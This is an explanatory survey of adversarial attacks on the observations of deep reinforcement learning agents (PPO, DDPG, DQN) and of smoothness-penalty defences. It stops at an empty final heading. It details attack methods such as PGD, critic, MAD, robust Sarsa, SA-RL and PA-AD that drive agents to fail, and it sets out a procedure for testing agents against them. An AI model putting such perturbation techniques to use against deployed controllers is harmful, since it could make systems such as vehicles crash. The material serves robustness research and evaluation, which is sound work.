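# Policy regularisation for deep reinforcement learning under adversarial observations in PPO, DDPG and DQN

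## Background on PPO, DDPG, DQN and false observations

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose actions by trial and error. Each action receives a score, and training adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. The resulting program, called the agent, perceives its environment only through observations, such as joint angles, a position fix or the pixels of a screen. These observations can be wrong because sensors are noisy, and an attacker who gets between the sensor and the agent can choose the error that does the most harm.

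Policy regularisation is a defence against such errors. It adds a smoothness penalty to the training loss. The penalty grows with the largest change in action that any small error in the observation could cause. This is meant to make the agent act much the same on a slightly false observation as on the true one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues derived the penalty from a formal model of the problem in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), and added it to three common algorithms: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and the deep Q-network (DQN).

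### Reinforcement learning in one task

InvertedPendulum is a small task in the physics simulator MuJoCo. A cart with a pole hinged to its top runs along a rail, and the agent has to keep the pole from falling. The state s consists of four numbers: the position of the cart, the angle of the pole, and the speed of each. The action a is a force that pushes the cart left or right. The agent receives a reward r of 1 for every time step the pole stays up. An episode ends when the pole tips too far or after 1,000 steps, so the highest possible total reward is 1,000.

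After each action a, the simulator produces the next state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a), which depends only on the current state s and the action. A problem with this structure is called a Markov decision process (MDP).

Agents usually train on a discounted sum of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.99 for all three algorithms. At 0.99, a point 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of a point now, and balancing a pole forever at one point per step gives a discounted sum of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Test scores are undiscounted sums, so a perfect agent can have a value of about 100 during training and a return of 1,000 in a table of results.

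The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. Where the rule involves chance, π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Three further quantities describe how well a policy does:

- The value function V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s onwards.
- The action-value function Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a and only then goes back to its policy.
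- The advantage is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Suppose the pole leans to the right. Pushing the cart right brings it back under the pole and has Q = 95, while pushing it left most likely lets the pole fall and has Q = 15. If the policy pushes right nine times in ten, V is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 15 = 87. The advantage is then +8 for the right push and −72 for the left push. The agent has to estimate these numbers from experience, and the three algorithms differ mainly in which of them they estimate and how they use the estimate to choose an action.

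### What each algorithm learns, and where a penalty fits

DQN suits tasks with a short list of possible actions, such as the joystick moves of an Atari game. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih and colleagues trained it using only raw screen pixels and the score. They used the same architecture and training procedure for every game, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, but a network trained for one game could not play another well.

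DQN's network takes an observation and estimates Q(s, a) for each action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves during training. Each experience (s, a, r, s′) is stored in a replay buffer, from which training draws random batches. For each item, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ max Q′(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ and Q′ is an older copy of the network, updated only occasionally. The temporal-difference loss measures the gap between estimate and target. The smoothness penalty, multiplied by a weight κ, is added to this loss. DQN is the only one of the three algorithms in which the network that predicts returns is also the policy, so the penalty directly affects the weights that must predict returns accurately.

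DQN does not work with continuous actions because its network has one output per possible action (*Reward Machines*, 2020), and a continuous action such as a force can take infinitely many values. Dividing the range into steps makes the number of actions finite, but it quickly becomes too large as joints are added. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an arm with seven joints, which has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions even with only three settings per joint.

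DDPG trains two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor, μ(s), outputs a single deterministic action, a vector with an entry for each motor. The critic estimates Q(s, a) much as DQN does, but its target, r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′)), uses the actor's action instead of a maximum over all actions. *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021) states the actor's objective as maximising the average of Q(s, μ(s)) over stored states, so that μ(s) comes close to the action with the highest Q. By the chain rule, the gradient is the product of how Q changes with the action and how the action changes with the actor's weights. To explore, the agent adds random noise to its actions during training but not during tests. In DDPG, the smoothness penalty goes in the actor's loss, which becomes −Q(s, μ(s)) plus κ times the penalty, while the critic's loss stays the same.

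PPO's policy is itself stochastic. For continuous control, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) uses a network with two hidden layers of 64 units that outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution, from which the agent samples its action. A second network estimates V, and there is no Q network. The algorithm runs the current policy for a number of steps and then estimates the advantage of each action taken. This advantage is the sum of the discounted rewards over the next k steps, plus γᵏ times V of the state reached after those steps, minus V of the state in which the action was taken. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

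Large updates of this kind can wreck a policy, so PPO limits them. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A )

where clip holds ρ between the two limits and c is typically 0.2. If an action had a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the action has become 20 per cent more likely, and there is nothing to gain from pushing further. Changes that make the objective worse still count in full. Schulman and colleagues compared versions on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the version with no limit averaged −0.39. (Most papers write this c as ε, which has nothing to do with the ε that measures an attack.)

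The PPO objective is designed to take extra terms, and Schulman and colleagues allow for a value-error term and a bonus for randomness. The smoothness penalty is added to the policy part of the loss in the same way and leaves the training of V unchanged. It resembles their penalty on the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the old and new policies. However, their penalty compares two policies at the same state to keep training stable, while the smoothness penalty compares a single policy's outputs at two observations.

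### Acting on a false observation

In an example similar to one that Zhang and colleagues use, a car steers by GPS along a road beside a wall. The car is at s, but the receiver reports ν(s), a point half a metre further from the wall. The policy receives only ν(s), so it outputs the steering that would be right at that point. Because the car is actually moving from s, the half-metre error is enough to put it into the wall.

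Zhang and colleagues call the formal version a state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. It is an ordinary MDP with one extra item, the perturbation set B(s), which contains every observation the attacker may show when the true state is s. A time step then runs as follows:

1. The world is in state s.
2. The attacker picks an observation ν(s) from B(s).
3. The agent chooses its action a from π(·|ν(s)).
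4. The world pays the reward and moves to s′ with probability p(s′|s, a), both according to the true s.

The false observation enters only at step 3, so the attacker can affect the outcome only through the agent's response to it. A policy that ignored its observations would be immune to the attack but useless in most tasks. Much of the difficulty of the subject is in making a policy less sensitive to false observations while keeping it responsive enough to perform its task.

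At the next step the attacker starts again from the new true state, with B(s′), so the error in the observation does not build up over time. The damage still builds up, because a car that has drifted towards the wall stays there until a later action corrects it.

In the formal analysis, ν is a fixed function of the current state. This fits attacks on an agent whose weights no longer change, where the same state always leads to the same perturbation. Zhang and colleagues leave attackers that use memory to future work. For a given policy and ν, the value under attack is the expected discounted return when the agent acts on ν(s) at every step. The strongest attacker is the ν that minimises this value, and it changes with the policy.

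In a partially observable MDP, a more familiar model of bad sensors, each observation has a fixed probability given the true state, as with ordinary measurement noise. This model does not cover adversarial observations, because an attacker need not choose them at random.

### How far an observation may move

With no limit on B(s) the attacker could show the same frozen picture from start to finish, and there would be little left to study. Most experiments use a simple limit. Every coordinate of the observation may move by at most ε:

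B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }

This set is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which is a square when there are two coordinates. The radius ε is called the perturbation budget. It applies to each coordinate separately, so the adversary can change every coordinate by up to ε at once, and can do so again at every time step.

In MuJoCo tasks the coordinates come in different units. Lillicrap and colleagues pointed out that positions and velocities on different scales make learning harder, and they normalised each coordinate. Attacks need normalisation too, because a single attack budget ε could otherwise be trivial for a speed and enormous for an angle. Zhang and colleagues therefore apply the budget to normalised states. For DDPG they divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, measured on an ordinary agent with no attacker. Their budget of 0.05 for Walker2d, a two-legged walking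 robot, thus lets the attacker change each coordinate by up to 0.05 standard deviations. Their budgets for other tasks are larger: 0.075 for the one-legged Hopper, 0.2 for the four-legged Ant, 0.3 for InvertedPendulum, and 1.5 for Reacher, an arm that stretches towards a target. A change of 1.5 standard deviations is a large disturbance, and results at such different budgets are weak evidence of which task is more fragile.

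For Atari games, Zhang and colleagues scale pixel brightness to run from 0 to 1 and set ε to 1/255, one step on the usual 256-level scale. A person would not see a change this small, but in Pong it was enough to lower an ordinary DQN agent's score from a perfect 21 to −21, the lowest possible. Most images inside such a ball are ones the game would never produce, although B(s) is formally defined as a set of states.

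*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) instead allows only perturbations that leave the best action unchanged. In the car example, the set would include an error if driving straight on is best at both the true and the reported position, but not if swerving is best at the reported position. Under this condition, one policy can be the best both with and without an attacker, which an ε-ball does not guarantee. This narrower set is hard to use in practice because checking whether an error belongs to it requires already knowing the best action in each state, which is what training is supposed to find out.

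### Attacks that are not on observations

Several related problems are also called robust reinforcement learning. In the car example, ice on the road changes the dynamics, so the same steering has a different result even though the agent knows exactly where it is. Robust MDPs model this case and suit changes in physical quantities such as mass or length. A fault that turns the wheels two degrees further than the agent commanded is an attack on actions, and it would hurt even an agent that ignored its observations. Another driver who tries to force the car off the road is an opponent in a game, who changes the true state directly.

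Attacks that tamper with rewards or training data, for example by adding doctored drives to a set of recorded ones, do their damage while the agent is still learning. In the SA-MDP setting, the attacker acts after training, when the agent's weights are fixed. A defence may still simulate attacks during training to prepare the agent for them.

Attacks on observations were first published in 2017. Zhang and colleagues recount that Huang and colleagues attacked Atari agents with a gradient method from image classification, and that Kos and Song used the agent's value function to guide the search for a perturbation. In the same year, Lin and colleagues attacked only at selected time steps and lured agents towards a state chosen by the attacker, and Behzadan and Munir attacked DQN agents without access to their weights, using perturbations that transferred from another network.

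### Clean return, attacked return and relative loss

Clean return is the total reward an agent earns in an episode with no attack. Attacked return is the total it earns while an attacker alters its observations. Relative loss is the clean return minus the attacked return, divided by the clean return. Li and colleagues call clean return "natural return", attacked return "robust return", and the negative of relative loss "robustness".

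An agent's return under attack can't be interpreted without knowing which attack was used. Zhang and colleagues tested five attacks on an ordinary DDPG agent that scored the full 1,000 points in InvertedPendulum when not attacked. It still scored 1,000 under four of the attacks, but only 92 under the fifth. Researchers therefore tend to report the lowest return over a set of attacks, though this is only an upper bound on the return under the strongest possible attack.

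Relative loss has a different flaw in that it ignores how much reward an agent earns. An agent that earns 100 points whatever it observes loses nothing under attack. An agent that drops from 1,000 points to 400 loses 60 per cent, but it still earns four times as much under attack as the first.

This also happens in real experiments. In the Ant task, at an attack budget of 0.15, Li and colleagues trained one agent against the strongest attacker they could compute. Its return fell from 1,709 to 1,648 under the worst of six attacks, a loss of less than 4 per cent. Ordinary PPO returned 5,381 without an attack and −3,107 under its worst one. On these figures, ordinary PPO has the higher average return if fewer than about 44 per cent of episodes are attacked, but average return is a poor basis for choosing an agent where a single crash is unacceptable.

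The ratio is also misleading when returns are negative. In Ant, ordinary PPO's return falls below zero under attack, giving a loss of 158 per cent. In Reacher, even a good agent has a negative return. The ordinary DDPG agent of Zhang and colleagues fell from −4.37 to −27.87 there, but the formula gives a relative loss of about −540 per cent, which wrongly implies that the attack greatly improved performance. For such tasks, only the two returns themselves are useful.

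## Choosing the attacks that test an agent

All the attacks in common use are limited to the same perturbation set B(s), but they differ in how the attacker picks a false observation ŝ from it. This difference can determine whether an agent looks safe. Zhang and colleagues trained a PPO agent with no defence on the Hopper robot. It earned 3,168 points with no attack, 2,915 under random noise and 779 under an attack called robust Sarsa, where the noise and the attack had the same budget of 0.075.

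### Noise and gradient attacks

Random noise is the weakest attack because it has no objective. The attacker adds a random error between −ε and ε to each coordinate, and most of these errors partly cancel out inside the network. If an output is a plain sum of n coordinates, the worst allowed error moves it √(3n) times as far as a typical random one, which is about 6 times for Hopper's 11 coordinates and about 145 times for an 84 × 84 image. Noise reasonably tests how an agent copes with a noisy sensor, but an agent that passes may still fail badly against someone who chooses the errors.

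The usual stronger attack against DQN is projected gradient descent (PGD), which tries to make another action's value overtake that of a*, the action with the highest Q at the true observation. At each step, the attack calculates how each pixel of the perturbed observation ŝ affects Q(ŝ, a*) relative to the other actions' values. It then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers this relative value, limiting each pixel's total change to ε. With ten steps at ε = 1/255, Zhang and colleagues cut an ordinary DQN agent's return from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist.

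An attack's strength depends partly on its number of steps. Zhang and colleagues also ran 50 steps against their most robust agents, a sensible check that ten were enough, and return fell no further. But a failed search doesn't prove that no harmful observation exists. That proof requires a bound on the network's outputs, which can be computed without running an attack.

An attack that steers the agent away from its best action may do little harm if the second-best is nearly as good. Pattanaik and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed pushing the agent towards the action with the lowest Q-value instead. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) compared the two objectives on DQN agents. In RoadRunner, attacking the best action reduced the return from 46,278 to 17,012, while aiming for the lowest Q-value reduced it to 5,765. In Pong, attacking the best action was more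 effective, leaving a return of −10 compared with 14 for the lowest-Q attack. Neither objective is reliably stronger, so it makes sense to try both.

### Which value the attacker should lower

A robot's actions are continuous, so there is no short list of Q values to compare. The critic attack uses a learned value estimate to find out which changes of action do harm. The attacker should choose the ŝ in B(s) that minimises

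Q(s, π(ŝ))

The true state s goes in the first place because the false observation changes only the agent's action.

It is tempting to lower V(ŝ) instead, which amounts to showing the agent the worst state allowed. This is a mistake, because V(ŝ) is the value of really being at ŝ, and the agent is not there. Take the car beside the wall again, with invented values and two possible false readings:

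| False reading | V(ŝ) | Agent's response | Q(s, π(ŝ)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a metre nearer the wall | 60 | Steers away from the wall | 88 |
| Half a metre further from the wall | 95 | Steers towards the wall | 20 |

An attacker who minimises V picks the first reading, which makes the car move away from danger, whereas one who minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)) picks the second, which makes the car hit the wall.

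The attack by Pattanaik and colleagues made a version of this mistake. It followed the gradient of Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), which equals V(ŝ) for a deterministic policy. Zhang and colleagues used Q(s, π(ŝ)) instead and found the corrected attack more successful. The calculation is similar to DDPG's actor update, but the attacker adjusts the observation to lower Q, whereas DDPG adjusts the actor's weights to raise it.

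Because PPO has no Q network, Zhang and colleagues ran its critic attack on V(ŝ) despite the flaw, and the results were erratic. The attack reduced the Hopper score to 1,799 points, but the Walker2d score under attack was 4,589, slightly higher than the 4,480 under random noise.

Even with the right objective, the attack depends on the quality of the critic. If the critic learned badly or gives unhelpful gradients, the attack fails and the agent looks robust for a reason unrelated to its policy. The agent doesn't use its critic after training, so a weak critic offers no protection against an attacker who builds a better one.

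### MAD and robust Sarsa

Zhang and colleagues designed two attacks that do without the agent's own critic. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack looks for the observation that changes the action most. PPO's policy is a Gaussian with mean μ and a covariance Σ that is the same in every state, and the attacker maximises

(μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))

This is twice the KL divergence between the policy's outputs at s and at ŝ. The factor Σ⁻¹ divides each motor's squared change by that motor's variance. A shift of 0.2 contributes 4 if the motor's standard deviation is 0.1, but 0.16 if it is 0.5. DDPG's policy is deterministic, so the attacker maximises the plain squared distance between the two actions.

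MAD takes little compute because the attacker has nothing to train. However, it maximises the change in action whether or not that change does any harm. It is also a poor test, if used alone, of an agent trained with a smoothness penalty, because the penalty reduces the same change in action during training. A good result may show only that the training met its objective.

Robust Sarsa (RS) goes back to values, but the attacker learns them afresh. Sarsa is an old method for estimating the value of a policy, named after the five items it records at each step: s, a, r, s′ and a′. The attacker runs the finished agent, collects these records and trains a new Q network on them. For each record the loss is

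[ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]² + λ max ( Q(s, â) − Q(s, a) )²

where the maximum is over actions â close to a, within 0.05 if actions run from 0 to 1. The first term makes Q predict the agent's returns. The second discourages sharp changes in Q between neighbouring actions. Without it, the network may have false dips right beside a good action, and the attacker would waste its budget chasing them. The attacker then puts this Q into the corrected critic attack.

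The returns that Zhang and colleagues measured for unprotected PPO, averaged over 50 episodes, show how much depends on the attack:

| Task and ε | No attack | Noise | Critic | MAD | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

Walker2d is the most worrying case. Someone who tested it only with noise, the critic attack and MAD would report a loss of about 3 per cent and conclude that ordinary PPO needs no defence there, but under RS the loss is 80 per cent. On Humanoid, MAD does nearly as much damage as RS, so MAD's weakness on one robot is a poor guide to its strength on another.

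### The best attacker solves an ordinary MDP

RS estimates Q from records of the agent acting without an attacker, so its value for each action assumes that no attacks will follow. Sun and colleagues prove that one-step attacks of this kind can miss the strongest attacker.

Suppose the agent comes to a fork. One path is safe and earns 6 points. The other leads to a bridge, where a correct step earns 10 points and a wrong one earns nothing. The agent takes the bridge path with probability 0.7 and steps correctly at the bridge with probability 0.9, so the bridge path earns 9 points on average when there is no attack. False observations can shift the agent's probabilities by up to 0.2 at the fork and 0.5 at the bridge.

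An RS attacker compares 9 points for the bridge with 6 for the safe path, so it pushes the agent towards the safe path. At the bridge it cuts the chance of a correct step to 0.4, which lowers the bridge's value to 4. The expected return is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 5. A better attacker accounts for its later attack at the bridge and pushes the agent towards the bridge instead, which lowers the expected return to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.2.

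Planning of this sort is what reinforcement learning is for, and it turns out that the attacker's problem is an ordinary MDP as long as the agent's policy stays the same. The agent can then count as part of the environment. The parts of the attacker's MDP are:

- The state is the true state s.
- The action is the false observation ŝ, which must lie in B(s).
- The reward is −r, the negative of what the agent earns.
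- The probability of reaching s′ is Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a), which combines the agent's response to ŝ with the real dynamics.

If the agent went on learning, π would change and these probabilities would change with it. With π fixed they are constant, and the agent's value under the strongest attack satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) [ r + γV(s′) ]

Zhang and colleagues prove that applying the right-hand side repeatedly, from any starting guess, converges to the true values. In the example, this gives 4 for the bridge and then 4.2 for the fork. The strongest attacker needs neither memory nor randomness, because under mild conditions an ordinary MDP has a best policy that uses neither.

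A follow-up paper by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, solves the attacker's MDP for a small grid with a target worth 1 point and traps worth −1 each. The agent's policy is an exact table, not a neural network, and it always reaches the target when there is no attack. The attacker can report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one, and the plan it finds sends the agent into a trap endlessly. So even without the odd behaviour of neural networks, a policy can be perfect for true observations and still be easy to mislead.

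### Attackers that learn: SA-RL and PA-AD

A robot has too many states to list in a table, so the 2021 paper trains the attacker with deep reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues call this attack SA-RL. The attacker is a second neural network, which receives the true state s and outputs a change Δ. The program adds Δ to s, clips the result to B(s) and passes it to the agent. It then stores (s, Δ, −r, s′), and PPO trains the attacker on these records as it would train any other agent. Training the attacker requires running the agent many times, but it doesn't require access to the agent's weights or gradients.

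The theory guarantees that a best attacker exists, but not that PPO will find it. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks for this reason, and they trained 100 to 200 attackers with different settings against each agent.

These attackers considerably lowered the scores of agents that had done well in earlier tests. In the Ant task, an SA-PPO agent scored 3,412 under RS but 2,511 under SA-RL. The ordinary PPO agent scored 268 under RS because it almost stopped moving. Under SA-RL it ran the wrong way and scored −872.

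A stronger attack can also change which agent scores higher. Under RS, a Hopper agent trained on observations altered by the critic attack scored 1,219 points and unprotected PPO scored 794, so the training seemed to have helped. Under the stronger SA-RL attack, the trained agent scored 291 and unprotected PPO scored 636.

SA-RL has trouble with large observations because the attacker has to choose a change for every coordinate. Ant has 111 coordinates and a game screen has thousands. PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), the attack of Sun and colleagues, divides the work between a "director" and an "actor". The director, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses which action to trick the agent into taking. The actor, which is a gradient calculation and not a trained network as in DDPG, then searches B(s) for the observation that brings the agent closest to that action. In an Atari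 game, the director has at most 18 moves to choose from, however many pixels the screen has.

In theory, splitting the task does not weaken the attack. If the attacker changes a policy's probabilities in one state along a straight line, the expected return never falls and then rises again, so it is always lowest at one end. The actor can therefore push as far as the budget allows in the direction the director picks, and Sun and colleagues prove that the best director gives the strongest possible attack. As with SA-RL, the proof concerns the optimal solution to the attacker's problem, which training may not reach. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD needs the agent's weights.

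The advantage is clearest on images. In Pong, with a budget of only 0.0002 (a twentieth of the usual 1/255), SA-RL lowered a DQN agent's return from 21 to 20 and PA-AD lowered it to −21. SA-RL had the same number of training steps and simply hadn't learned a useful attack. On robots the two are closer. The table combines the results of both papers for PPO with and without the smoothness penalty:

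| Task and agent | No attack | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
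| Ant, PPO | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |

The SA-PPO agent still does better than ordinary PPO in every task under its own worst attack, but how much better depends heavily on the attack. On Walker2d, the penalty adds about 2,500 points under RS and about 240 under PA-AD. On Ant, the SA-PPO agent kept 2,511 points under SA-RL, then the strongest known attack, but scored below zero under PA-AD. PA-AD is not a sufficient test on its own either, since SA-RL harmed the ordinary PPO agent more on HalfCheetah.

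Figures from different papers may not be comparable, even for attacks with the same name. The 2020 and 2021 papers report the same clean return for ordinary PPO on Hopper, so they probably tested the same agent. Yet its return under random noise was 2,915 in one paper and 2,101 in the other. Chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large over 50 episodes, so the two programs most likely add noise differently.

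### A test procedure

Based on these results, a reasonable test for a PPO or DDPG agent has five steps. A test for a DQN agent uses PGD and attacks that target the lowest-Q action instead of MAD and RS.

1. Fix ε before training, in normalised units, and use the same value for every agent. A small enough ε makes any agent look robust, and a tester who picks it after seeing the results can favour one method without meaning to. The budgets in the tables above are a sensible default for these robots because other papers use them too.

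2. Train the RS, SA-RL and PA-AD attackers from scratch against each finished agent. An attacker that learned the weaknesses of one policy may do little to another, which would then look safer than it is. If the agent has memory, the SA-RL attacker should have it too, as in the 2021 tests. At least one attack should be of a kind that the agent didn't meet in training. Sun and colleagues trained a Hopper agent against PA-AD attackers, and it kept 2,521 points under PA-AD but only 1,529 under SA-RL.

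3. Vary the attackers' settings. For each agent, Zhang and colleagues trained 30 RS value networks as well as the SA-RL attackers, for which they tried learning rates from 0.3 to 3 times the agent's own and different amounts of randomness. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, used 2,328 attackers per agent and found that the strongest type varied from agent to agent.

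4. Report the lowest average return over all attackers, next to the clean return and the result for each type of attack. Every agent should face the same number of attackers, because the lowest of many noisy averages is partly luck. If returns vary by 800 points between episodes and each average covers 50 episodes, the lowest of 100 equally strong attackers will come out about 280 points too low. Running the strongest attacker again on fresh episodes removes this error.

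5. Repeat the whole training with many random seeds, since two runs with identical settings can produce very different agents. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 PPO agents per setting in 2020 and 21 in 2021. In the 2021 tests they ranked the 21 agents by their lowest return under noise, the critic attack, MAD and RS, and ran SA-RL only against the median one. This saves a great deal of computing time, but the median agent under weaker attacks need not be the median under SA-RL. Where time allows, it is better to run the learned attackers against several of the agents and report the spread.

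## Why training on attacked observations fails

The most obvious defence is naive adversarial training, which attacks the agent's observations during training so that the agent can learn to cope, but leaves the reinforcement learning algorithm unchanged. Adversarial training works well for image classifiers, but in the 2020 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the naive version rarely made agents more robust, and some agents barely learned the task.

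### How the training works

With PPO, one round of training has four steps:

1. In the true state s, the attacker searches B(s) for a false observation ŝ. In the 2020 experiments it looked for the lowest V(ŝ) according to the agent's current value network, at either half of the time steps or all of them.
2. The agent samples an action from π(·|ŝ). The simulator pays the reward and moves on from the true s.
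3. After a batch of steps, the algorithm estimates the advantages and makes its usual clipped update, with ŝ in the place of s.
4. The next round repeats the attack on the updated agent.

With DQN, a gradient attack alters half of the frames. The agent acts on the altered frame ŝ, and the replay buffer stores it in the experience (ŝ, a, r, s′). When training later samples this experience, it updates Q(ŝ, a) just as it would for a genuine frame. The buffer in the 2020 experiments held 200,000 experiences, so an altered frame could affect training long after the attack.

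Training on attacked inputs is easier in image classification because the correct answer stays fixed. A slightly altered photo of a cat still shows a cat, so training can still use the label "cat". An agent has no such label. If a false reading sends the car towards the wall, the low reward shows that the steering was bad but not what would have been better. The mistake also affects later data because the car is now closer to the wall, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photo doesn't change the next.

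Some evidence suggests that the missing label matters. Fischer and colleagues (2019), whose results Zhang and colleagues cite, treated a DQN's actions as labels and trained a network to imitate them, using a defence from image classification. The network scored 18 points under attack in Pong, whereas naive adversarial training scored −21. The comparison is uneven, since Fischer and colleagues tested with a weaker attack and their defence relied on guaranteed bounds instead of attacked images. Their network also did much worse than an ordinary DQN in BankHeist with no attack, scoring 239 points to the DQN's 1,308.

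### The 2020 results

The table gives the returns that Zhang and colleagues measured for ordinary agents and for agents attacked during half of their training steps. Attacked return is the lowest return over five attacks for PPO and DDPG, and the return under ten-step PGD for DQN.

| Algorithm and task | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Naive training, clean | Naive training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
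| PPO, Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 174 | 42 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | −11 | −12 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 234 | 98 |
| DDPG, Ant | 1,487 | 142 | 1,522 | 31 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 3,302 | 606 | 2,694 | 41 |
| DDPG, InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 | 39 |
| DDPG, Reacher | −4.4 | −27.9 | −5.2 | −25.8 |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 1,870 | 790 | 1,818 | 837 |
| DQN, Pong | 21 | −21 | 10.1 | −21 |
| DQN, Freeway | 34 | 0 | 25.4 | 0 |
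| DQN, BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,126 | 9 |

The clean returns for DDPG with naive training come from the paper's appendix. The main-text table repeats the ordinary agents' clean returns and standard deviations in that row, which looks like a copying error.

The PPO agents barely learned their tasks. When every step was attacked, they did even worse, scoring 6 on Hopper and −113 on Walker2d. Most of the DDPG agents learned their tasks about as well as usual but didn't become robust. On Walker2d and Reacher they did slightly better under attack than ordinary DDPG, but these gains are much smaller than the variation between episodes. The DQN agents had somewhat lower returns without attacks and did no better under attack.

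The collapse of PPO may not be typical. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues again trained PPO agents under the critic attack. The median of 21 Hopper agents scored 2,755 with no attack, and the median Walker2d agent scored 4,058. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the 2020 results, because PPO collapsed in all three tasks at both levels of attack. The two training programs probably differed in some important detail. Even without a collapse, naive training was a poor defence in 2021, when the Hopper agent did worse under the SA-RL attack than unprotected PPO.

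### Possible causes

One possible cause is that the agent fails too early to learn much. When a Hopper robot falls, its episode ends and a new one begins. PPO trains only on what the current policy has just done, so if attacks make the robot fall at once, the data come mostly from the start of episodes and include very little hopping. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that strong attacks can remove the feedback an agent needs to improve. This explanation fits the Hopper score of 6, but it is an inference. Training PPO normally on Hopper and adding the attacks later would test it directly.

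The PPO training attack also had the wrong objective, because it minimised V(ŝ) rather than the value of the agent's response. The agents may therefore have trained on many false observations that did them little harm, which could explain why they remained vulnerable to better attacks. The wrong objective explains the collapse less convincingly, because the same attack lowered an ordinary Walker2d agent's score by less than 1 per cent.

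The best evidence on attack quality comes from Zhang and colleagues, who in 2021 replaced the critic attack with a learned attacker and kept PPO and the same type of network. Return under attack rose in all four tasks, including from 291 to 976 on Hopper and from 733 to 2,213 on Walker2d. The agents with learned attackers probably also trained for longer, but longer training had not made ordinary PPO more robust to strong attacks.

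The DDPG results suggest that a better objective is not enough by itself. DDPG has a Q network, which an attacker can use to look for harmful actions. Agents trained with the critic attack at every step did worse against that attack than ordinary DDPG agents, scoring 174 instead of 1,000 on InvertedPendulum and 62 instead of 2,504 on Hopper. Part of the drop may be due to the test, because the attack uses each agent's own critic and some critics guide it better than others.

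Under attack, several true states can also produce the same observation. A GPS reading in the middle of the lane might come from a car half a metre to the left or right, and a policy that uses only the current reading must respond the same way to both. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proved that an agent facing a fixed attacker is in a partially observable MDP, where the best policy usually depends on earlier observations and actions.

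On the grid where an attacker could endlessly send a memoryless agent into a trap, a planning program found a controller with eight memory states that earned almost the full reward against the same attacker. The robot agents used an LSTM, a neural network with memory. When they trained against learned attackers, memory raised their return under attack in all four tasks. Memory helped less reliably in ordinary training. On HalfCheetah, for example, PPO's return under attack was −886 with memory and −660 without it. Agents seem to need experience of attacks to learn how to use memory against them.

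The attack also changes whenever the policy does. When an update protects the agent from one perturbation, the attacker switches to another, and an altered frame in a replay buffer may no longer fool the current network. Zhang and colleagues also proved in 2020 that in some problems no memoryless policy is best in every state when each policy faces its own strongest attacker, so training may have no single best policy to aim for. None of these experiments isolates the effect of these changes in the attack, but stale attacks were probably not the main problem. In the 2020 results, PPO suffered more than DDPG, even though PPO collects new experiences for each update and DDPG reuses up to a million old ones.

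For Atari games, Zhang and colleagues suspect a simpler cause, which is that the network reacts too sharply to tiny changes in pixels. Unlike a smoothness penalty, adding attacked frames to the buffer doesn't directly limit this sensitivity.

### Alternating training with a learned attacker

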